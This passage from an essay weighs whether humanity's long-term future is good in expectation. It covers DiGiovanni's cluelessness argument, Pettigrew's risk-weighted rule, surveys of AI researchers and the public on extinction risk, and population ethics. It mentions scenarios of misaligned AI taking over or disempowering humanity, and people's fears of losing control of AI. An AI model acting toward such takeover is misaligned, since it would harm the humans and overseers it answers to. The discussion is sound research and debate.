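*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) proposes replacing the single expected value with a range. Suppose a fourth person, Dina, has read all the arguments and finds that reasonable ways of weighing them support any figure from −20 to +50 for the value given survival. In DiGiovanni's view, her evidence doesn't single out one of these figures, which is different from her being unsure which one is true.

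If extinction is worth 0, a project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth somewhere between −0.2 and +0.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. Under DiGiovanni's rule, we can call one option better than another only if it is better on every reasonable weighing, so Dina can't call the project better or worse than doing nothing.

Dina can't call them equal either. If they were equal, any small bonus would make the project better. But if the project also does some good in the near term, worth 0.1, its total value is between −0.1 and +0.6, and she still can't rank it. She has no more reason to choose 15, the midpoint of her range, than 5 or 25. Choosing 15 would make the original project worth 0.15.

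Dina usually can't avoid the problem by working to improve the future instead, because few projects leave the chance of survival unchanged. For her, as for Bashir and Carla, a project that adds one unit to the value given survival is worth 0.9. But if it might also raise or lower the chance of survival by two percentage points, its total effect could be anything from about −0.1 to +1.9.

DiGiovanni thinks such ranges are very wide because of what he calls unawareness. Some of the outcomes that matter most have never occurred to us, and we picture others too vaguely to evaluate them. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers many different futures, some of which may be far better than others. People who try to do the most good also keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions, which suggests there are more to discover.

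DiGiovanni argues that we have no reason to think the considerations we haven't discovered cancel out exactly, because each discovery should change what we expect of the ones still to come. The considerations we know about also aren't a fair sample, since people are more likely to notice ideas that interest them. A commenter replied that if we know our sample is biased, we should correct for the bias. DiGiovanni answered that we have evidence of biases in several directions and don't know their net effect.

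This is the most persuasive form of the argument, because it doesn't make all planning impossible. DiGiovanni allows us to trust our intuitions where we understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. Most everyday decisions meet both conditions if we judge them by their local effects, but decisions about what happens after humanity settles space don't.

### Doubts at the Center on Long-Term Risk

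Carla could be certain that preventing suffering comes first and still not know whether a given project would prevent any. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to reduce s-risks, has faced this problem for years. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, discussions about the danger of large unintended harms had led some staff to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty.

The group's executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton wrote of having become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work on s-risks, meaning whether it lowers or raises expected suffering. For six years, Clifton had thought this was the most important work in the world. The three other researchers on the conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff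 and the board had not. Clifton took a part-time role leading animal welfare funding at the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, but wasn't confident that this work avoids the same problem.

The new leaders, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that the group was probably unaware of many important considerations, and added that it is hard to find robust ways to prevent such unlikely outcomes. They still thought the mission should continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* describes research on how language models develop undesirable personas and on how AI systems could avoid catastrophic conflict. The center is also developing ways to check whether this work will reduce s-risks.

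The group therefore split rather than changing its mind. Colleagues who knew the same arguments well reached different conclusions, as Buhler would expect when a question depends on judgement calls.

### Must we guess anyway?

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to far more than extinction. If the argument works, concern for everyone's welfare, however distant, currently gives us no overall reason to prefer any action to any other. Many people would rather reject a premise than accept this. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action is best for the whole universe, so a strong feeling about it is poor evidence. Dina would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

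Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) considers whether we may as well assume the argument is wrong, since no action is better than any other if it is right. That would work if only impartial welfare mattered. But if Dina also values honesty and compassion, the argument gives her a reason to choose by those values, and ignoring it could change her choice. In *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Buhler suggests testing how far cluelessness extends by starting with an idealised choice about a certain catastrophe, adding realistic complications one at a time, and looking for the point where a justified preference becomes arbitrary.

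Others defend making a precise best guess. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that we always have to choose something, so we must turn our uncertainty into a decision. That shows that Dina will do one thing or another, but not that she has an impartial reason to prefer it. Another objection is that she could lose out through a series of trades. Suppose she can't rank the survival project against doing nothing, even when the project comes with its bonus. She might trade the project with the bonus for doing nothing, then trade doing nothing for the project without the bonus, which she knows is worse than what she started with. DiGiovanni thinks this objection relies on a principle about sequences of choices that is less plausible than the argument it is meant to defeat. Dina could also avoid the loss by remembering what she has already given up.

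Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions. Lewis points out that good forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks similar reasoning should give guesses about the far future some value. This objection could narrow Dina's range more than the others, because it appeals to evidence. But a record of predicting elections is only weak evidence that someone can predict how civilisations in space will turn out, and DiGiovanni says it is unclear how to weigh such evidence against the ways our intuitions might mislead us.

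Another response keeps the ranges but changes the rule for choosing. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. Dina might then give to a malaria charity, because she knows it helps children now and has no idea what it does to the far future. Kollin and colleagues conclude that their approach favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. But the answer can depend on how we group the effects. A malaria donation also helps some people in the far future and harms others, so we can't simply treat the whole far future as one group to set aside.

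The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that ranges rule out more options than they seem to. Suppose nobody can say anything about the probability of some event, and Dina can choose 40 for certain, a bet that gives her 100 if the event happens, or a bet that gives her 100 if it doesn't. She can't rank either bet against the certain 40. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, her expected value is 50 whatever the probability is, so she shouldn't take the 40.

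Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable weighing. Clifton, one of the three judges, replied that this is a weak reason to choose it, since the same action may be terrible on another weighing. Thornley also conceded in the comments that a proposed shortcut for finding the ruled-out actions doesn't work. So cluelessness still leaves some guidance in principle, but Thornley's argument gives Dina little help with survival.

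Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, wants degrees of preference instead of a yes or no. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Dina's survival project has a midpoint of 0.15 and a half-width of 0.35, so it beats doing nothing to a degree of about 0.43. This seems a sensible way to tell close calls from clear ones. But if Dina's range for the value given survival went down to −60 instead of −20, the degree would be about −0.09, and the formula would favour doing nothing. Clifton's main worry is similarly that the edges of such ranges are too fuzzy for the formula to guide action.

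Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence that the critics failed, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton.

### Avoiding the worst even when the average is good

Someone who assigns exact probabilities to possible futures and calculates a positive expected value can still doubt that survival is worth promoting. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, rejects the assumption that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. For example, a birdwatcher might have to choose between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems rational to choose the first.

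Pettigrew uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each step up to the next best one, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well:

value = u₁ + R(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ is the value of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of about 0.35, so the second reserve is worth about 35 species and the birdwatcher chooses the reserve with a certain 49.

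Pettigrew applies the rule to four futures, whose value he measures in years of extraordinarily happy life. He compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities, one working for a long and happy future and the other for a painless end to humanity. The table shows how much each donation changes the probability of each future, in units of one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy future charity | Painless end charity |
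|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | about 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The first donation gains about 2 billion units in expected value, and the second loses about 2,000. With R(p) = p^1.5, the first loses about 1.5 billion and the second gains about 3 billion. The ranking reverses because p^1.5 changes 1.5 times as fast as p when p is near one, but only 0.0015 times as fast when p is one in a million. A small change in the chance of avoiding misery therefore counts a thousand times as much as the same change in the chance of bliss. Even an exponent of 1.1 reverses the ranking, and someone with that exponent would only just prefer 47 species for certain to an even chance of 100.

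Pettigrew argues that this may apply even to people who like risk. A mountain guide whose decision could badly injure the whole group should give extra weight to the most cautious climbers. Most people are risk-averse, so those who decide for future generations should perhaps be cautious too. He doesn't regard the argument as definitive, and expects many readers to treat its conclusion as proof that something has gone wrong.

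One reply is to reject Buchak's rule. Suppose the birdwatcher faces a second choice between seeing 49 species for certain and gambling on 100, but this gamble succeeds exactly when the first one fails. If she takes the certain option both times, she sees 98 species, but if she gambles both times, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows both choices are coming, the rule tells her to gamble twice. If she doesn't know, her mistake comes from missing information.

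Another reply is that a happy future would contain art, science and other achievements that are good in themselves, while a miserable one would contain nothing equally bad. Pettigrew accepts that this could change the answer but finds it a little ad hoc. On his numbers, with an exponent of 1.5, these goods would have to make the happy future about 600 times as valuable before the first charity ranked above the second.

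Buchak herself draws a different conclusion from her rule. In a 2019 lecture that Pettigrew cites, she argued that averting extinction should come before improving people's health today. But she thought improving health today should come before raising the chance of a wonderful future.

Pettigrew's result depends heavily on how the first donation changes the probabilities. In his example, a miserable future is a thousand times less likely than a happy one, yet the donation raises its probability by a third as much as it raises the happy one's. He defends this by pointing out that research meant to prevent disasters can also show people how to cause them, and mentions AI safety as an example. Suppose instead that a project moved the same amount of probability from extinction to the other three futures in proportion to their current probabilities. With an exponent of 1.5, the mediocre future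 would add about 9,000 units, the happy one would add 9 and the miserable one would subtract 9. Even a risk-averse chooser would then favour survival, unless there was a particular reason to think the project made misery more likely.

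## What researchers and the public expect of the future

The estimates so far have come from a small group of writers who have thought about the question for years. Surveys collect answers from thousands of people who haven't spent that time on it. Those answers are still guesses about the next million years, however many people share them, but they can show whether Anna's optimism or Carla's fear is common and how firmly people hold such views.

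### Mostly hopeful, seldom confident

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

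Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher gave a 10% probability to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Hardly any researchers were sure of the outcome, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half of those who leaned towards a good outcome gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who leaned towards a bad outcome gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI researchers therefore tend to lean the same way as Anna, but less confidently.

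Researchers were less hopeful than in 2016, when they gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 20%. Their median for an extremely bad outcome has stayed at 5%, but the share who thought such an outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The average probability given to an extremely bad outcome then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys.

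The total probability given to bad outcomes of any kind looks steadier. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and those experts saw about a one in three chance that advanced AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. In 2022, respondents gave the two bad categories a combined 31% on average. Different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so the match may be a coincidence.

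AI Impacts has since released the 2024 wave of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests at least that researchers did not become confidently optimistic in the following year.

People with other kinds of expertise give different figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and specialists in existential risk put it at 4.75%. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range political and economic questions, was 0.38%, about a twelfth of the specialists' figure. Nobody has a record on questions about human extinction, so it's hard to say how much weight the superforecasters' lower estimate deserves.

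### What a change of wording does

Each respondent in 2023 also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause this, another added a 100-year limit, and the third covered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI.

The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%, with the highest for the version about losing control. This is odd because that version covers only some of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so its median should have been no higher than the others. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

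The averages are also hard to reconcile. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares a Harvard audience with the AI Impacts sample, reports an average answer of 16.2% to the general version. The average for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%, even though that category should include nearly all cases of extinction and respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Some researchers may think humans could lose power without the outcome being extremely bad. Respondents also had to split 100% among five options, only one of which is a disaster, and this may have lowered the number.

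Small differences in wording matter even more for dates. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job only by 2116. A job is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, but defend the survey as one noisy source among several.

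The results are good evidence that many researchers take the possibility of disaster seriously, but they do little to show whether the risk is closer to 5% or 15%.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the results, Paul Christiano considered what would follow if researchers who worry about AI risk were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. About 40% of respondents gave something like extinction at least a 10% chance, but with that much bias, the share among all researchers would be about 20%. The same correction would cut the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 58% to about 32%, and the median estimate would fall below 5%.

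AI Impacts has evidence that the bias is smaller than this. According to the project's *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most useful check is to look at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, so people who were already worried about AI can't account for the headline figure.

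Sceptics may still have chosen not to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent researcher, read the questions and declined to answer them. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases and thinks they are too rare to matter much. A small group at either extreme has little effect on the median, but a few people who answer 90% can noticeably raise the average.

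The Harvard audience shows how much unchecked self-selection can skew results. Before an event on AI existential risk, people who had chosen to attend gave an average of 50.5% on a nearly identical question, three times the researchers' average. Two years of AI progress and slightly different wording may explain some of the gap. A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has the same problem, since people who think AI is safe rarely make a career of AI safety.

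### What people worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that asking researchers for probabilities was a mistake, because such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. In June and July 2024, the team instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

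Of the 3,718 researchers who wrote an answer, 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. When asked about the overall balance, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh its risks or the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's summary for Responsible AI UK, concludes "Our survey suggests not", but the data don't support that. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and regards a flood of false information as nearly certain could easily name misinformation as the greater worry and still be concerned about extinction. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was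 5%. Responses to the team's open question do show that few researchers rank worries by expected value over the long run, as a longtermist would.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control formed a separate category with 4.0%, and concentration of power another with 3.9%. Someone worried about an AI takeover or value lock-in might have been counted in either. An answer could be placed in up to three categories, so the categories overlap, but even added together these percentages come to only 11%.

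O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample than AI Impacts, but a smaller share of the people they invited responded. They wrote to 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

Other research confirms that experts worry more about specific harms than about the far future, though often because of how the question is posed. In 2023, 73% of the AI Impacts respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. They ranked this above a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. This result is relevant to value lock-in, but the question was about the next thirty years and did not cover whether such rule would last. Respondents could also have been concerned because they thought an outcome was likely, because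 they thought it would be terrible, or both.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an even shorter horizon. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safeguards, they still put five above 10%, including the centralisation of power. But a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and such a disaster need not change what the world is like in a thousand years.

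Researchers may also have become more cautious about speed. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 39% said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the change. Wanting to slow down also fits almost any view of the future. Anna might want it because she thinks a wonderful future is at stake, and Carla because she fears what AI would do to digital minds.

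### A question about lost value

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, ran a small survey that came closer to measuring what longtermists want to know. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the averages were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ran from about 2% to 98%.

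These numbers were higher than most published estimates at the time, which may be partly because the respondents had chosen careers in the field. One researcher suggested in the comments that people may also give lower figures in public to avoid seeming weird, and had noticed doing so in a couple of conversations about how soon advanced AI might arrive. Bensinger had expected more pessimism. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

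The wording "the overall value of the future" lets respondents consider animals, digital minds and outcomes worse than extinction, as well as a future that is pleasant but disappointing. One respondent found this confusing, because "drastically less" could describe either a ruined world or a great one that might have been much greater. This respondent gave a compromise figure, but would have given a lower one for the first meaning and a higher one for the second.

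But even a clear answer would not show how good someone expects the future to be. Bensinger's notes explained that the comparison for the first question was a similar world that had put a huge effort into technical safety research, not the best world imaginable. Suppose Anna thinks all of her 10% risk of catastrophe comes from AI, and that such an effort would remove it. She would answer 10%. Suppose Bashir expects humanity to miss 90% of its potential, mostly because of people's values, so he thinks the effort would raise the value of the future only from 10 to 12 out of 100. He would answer close to zero. Carla might not count extinction as a loss of value at all.

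The survey therefore measured how much its respondents thought depended on alignment. It is also five years old, and 44 people from a handful of organisations can't represent a field that has since grown and changed.

### The public

Studies of what the public expects of the far future have mostly been about whether humans will survive. In an online survey that Bruce Tonn published in 2009, 45% of almost 600 respondents believed humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it would take at least 5,000 years.

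Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley (2015) surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia about the next hundred years. About a quarter thought there was at least an even chance of humanity being wiped out, and 54% thought the same about our way of life ending. On the quality of the future rather than survival, around half agreed that the world's future looks grim, so we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. Because that statement combines a forecast with advice, we can't tell which part people agreed with. Almost 80% also thought that creating a better future would require changing our worldview and way of life, which implies that many of them thought a better future was possible.

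Newer polls are mostly about AI, and people outside the field are much more pessimistic than those in it. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. In the public survey, 28% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, about three times the share among researchers. More than a third of the public didn't believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

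In April 2026, King's College London found that 24% of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom thought AI was positive for humanity and 41% were afraid of it, though more people expected to use AI in future than not. Between a quarter and a third chose "don't know" for each statement.

Americans similarly fear AI while finding it useful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. In that poll, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A year later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will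 AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring.

The 53% is a share of people and the researchers' 5% is a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public sees ten times the danger. Nobody knows what respondents meant by "somewhat likely", and ordinary people's estimates of such risks are very unstable. In research that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of familiar rare events.

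The polls show that worry about AI is widespread and that most people want humans to remain in charge. A person can want that without having an opinion on whether a future under human control would be good, or good for anyone besides humans.

### The number nobody has asked for

In the question with five categories, researchers estimated the impact of machine intelligence on humanity, although AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results describes the question as one about the "overall value of the future". Because an impact is a change, someone who expects a dreadful future with or without AI could reasonably answer "more or less neutral", and so could someone who expects a superb one either way.

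The word "humanity" leaves out most of the beings whose welfare may determine whether the future is good or bad. If people flourished while vast numbers of farmed animals and digital workers suffered, the impact on humanity would still be extremely good. Respondents may not have thought of digital minds, but many would not find them far-fetched. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public both thought it more likely than not that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collects forecasts from specialists in the subject.

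The lowest category on the scale includes both a painless extinction and a galaxy full of torture. AI Impacts guesses that most of the probability in this category is for outcomes like extinction, because the direct questions about extinction got similar medians. This is plausible, but s-risks could matter a great deal even if they made up only a small part of that probability. The direct questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so readers can't tell from the answers how likely respondents think a world with nobody in it is, compared with one that AI systems run, with or without humans.

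The top category, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is just as broad. It would surely include common-sense utopia, which on the fussier moral views is worth only a small fraction of the best feasible future.

We can see how much this matters by treating the 2022 averages as a forecast of the future itself and assigning each category a value. The values below are invented, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100.

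| Impact | Average probability | Best outcomes are near the ideal | Best outcomes are common-sense utopias | The same, but half of the worst outcomes are s-risks worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 26% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 17% | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Expected value of the future | | 24.2 | 2.6 | −4.4 |

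The researchers' answers are consistent with a future that is, in expectation, fairly good, very disappointing or worse than nothing, depending on the value assigned to each outcome. Anyone who cites the 68% as evidence that the future is good in expectation has assumed those values without stating them.

No large survey seems to have directly measured whether researchers or the public think the expected value of the future is positive, or how large they think it is. Five critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz came closest on the first point in 2022, when they asked themselves whether lowering only extinction risk would be good in expectation. That was the right question, but five people are too few to generalize from.

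In a better survey, researchers could ask thousands of people to suppose that humanity avoids catastrophe this century, and then to say whether they expect what follows to be better or worse than an empty universe, counting every being that can feel. They could ask separately how close that future would come to the best feasible one, and how likely suffering on an astronomical scale would be. They would also need to ask how respondents weigh happiness against suffering, since people with opposite forecasts could give the same answer if they weigh the two differently. Many people would find these questions bizarre, and the wording would probably affect the answers at least as much as it does for questions about extinction.

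Researchers have spent a decade refining survey estimates of the risk to survival, but even rough answers about flourishing could be more useful than another such estimate. Suppose AI is the only threat to survival, and take the 2023 survey's two averages, 9% and 16%, as the chance of failing to survive. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, with flourishing at 10%, falling short of full flourishing is then about 91 times as large a problem as not surviving on the first figure, and about 47 times on the second. Raising the estimate of flourishing to 50% divides both ratios by nine.

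## How much suffering should count against happiness

Even if a survey settled the forecast and everyone agreed that the future would contain 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, they could still disagree about whether that future was better than nothing. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, this future is worth 95 − 5w, which is positive when w is below 19 and negative when it is above. Carla could accept the forecast but use a weight of 21, which gives a value of −10.

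On some moral views, it also matters who is happy and who suffers. Suppose the future consists of 100 people, 95 with good lives worth one unit each and five with lives so miserable that they are worth minus one unit each.

| Moral view | Value of this future |
|---|---|
| Total view with equal weights | 90 |
| Suffering weight of 3 | 80 |
| Suffering weight of 10 | 45 |
| Suffering weight of 19 | 0 |
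| Suffering weight of 100 | −405 |
| Only suffering counts | −5 |
| Lexical view (no happiness outweighs extreme suffering) | Worse than nothing if any of the five lives is bad enough |
| Procreation asymmetry (only miserable lives change the total) | −5 on the simplest reading, neither better nor worse than nothing on another |

### Equal weights and extra weight

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. Extinction would then be bad because it would prevent vast numbers of good lives.

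The main objection to the total view is that it can justify almost anything if the population is large enough. For any population with excellent lives, it implies that some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The total view also implies that we could improve the world by adding a billion people who are tortured all their lives, together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

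The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that comparisons like Parfit's may already affect whether human survival is good. Humans displace wild animals, and the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over forty years. If those animals have lives barely worth living, a planet full of them could contain more total welfare than a human civilisation that crowds them out. Giving suffering and happiness equal weight therefore doesn't guarantee that human survival is good, even if human lives are good.

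Mogensen finds compelling the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that suffering calls for a moral response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not. Giving suffering extra weight is one way to respect that idea, but it is hard to say what the weight should be, and a high one can override people's judgements about their own lives. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, point out that someone who counts only suffering must call a life of 95% happiness and 5% suffering bad, even if the person living it thinks it worthwhile. Giving suffering more than 19 times as much weight as happiness has the same consequence. A finite weight also does little about the tortured billion, because a weight of ten only means that it takes ten times as many barely good lives to make up for them.

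People may favor a high weight on suffering partly because they count its intensity twice. Torture seems far worse than any pleasure is good. But if a minute of torture is 20 times as intense as a minute of the greatest pleasure, it contains 20 times as many units, and a careful forecaster has already included them in the 5. The weight should cover only any extra importance that suffering has over equally intense happiness.

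### Suffering that nothing can make up for

On a lexical view, some lives are so terrible that no amount of happiness for other people can make up for them. If even one of the five miserable lives is that bad, the future is worse than nothing, even with 95 trillion happy people instead of 95. If none of them is that bad, the view can give the same answer as the total view.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this extreme-sounding view follows from claims many people would accept. One is that some number of lives of constant agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. Another is that, however many good lives we add to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives as well makes the world worse overall.

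1. A single life of agony must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first claim.
2. For any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. The single life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy ones too.

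Mogensen doesn't say we should accept the conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain at least one terrible life. A defender could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that nobody may ever experience it. They could also say that we have other reasons to keep humanity going, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what we should do. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that lexical views also have trouble with risk. On the simplest version, even a one in a trillion chance of one more life of agony would outweigh a certainty of a trillion happy lives.

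Readers who sympathise with those who walk away from Omelas may think they already hold a lexical view. Mogensen doubts this. Leaving the city does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as a judgement about which outcome is better. He imagines a case where the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He then no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

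Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

- The argument assumes that we can always say which of two populations is better, or that they are equally good. Giving this up doesn't help much. It would still follow that some number of lives of agony, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, so we would expect ten billion such lives even if each person had only a one in 10^18 chance of living one.
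- We could accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. The total view already implies this.
- We could hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a version that gives each life two scores, one for what matters deeply, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. The first score takes priority. The best human lives might then outweigh the lives of any number of chickens raised for meat, if those lives are only slightly bad. Many people think they are much worse than that.

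None of these options is comfortable, but the second and third seem easier to accept than the claim that one terrible life could make a future of trillions of happy people worse than no future at all.

### Whether happy people add value

According to the procreation asymmetry, creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* makes the related argument that suffering has a victim, while not creating a happy person deprives nobody.

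On the simplest reading, the 95 happy lives add nothing and the five miserable ones subtract five, so an empty world would be better. Some philosophers have concluded that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should welcome extinction. Mogensen replies that these philosophers assume something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and that people who accept the asymmetry have strong reasons to reject that assumption. He uses an example like the following, where the numbers are each person's lifetime welfare.

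| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 only adds people whose lives are worth living, so by the asymmetry World 1 is not better than World 2. World 3 has the same people as World 2 and seems better, because the third person gains four units and the second loses only two. World 1 therefore can't be better than World 3, because it would then also be better than World 2. This holds even though World 3 adds only one happy life and one miserable life to World 1. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because happy lives can cancel out something bad without adding any value.

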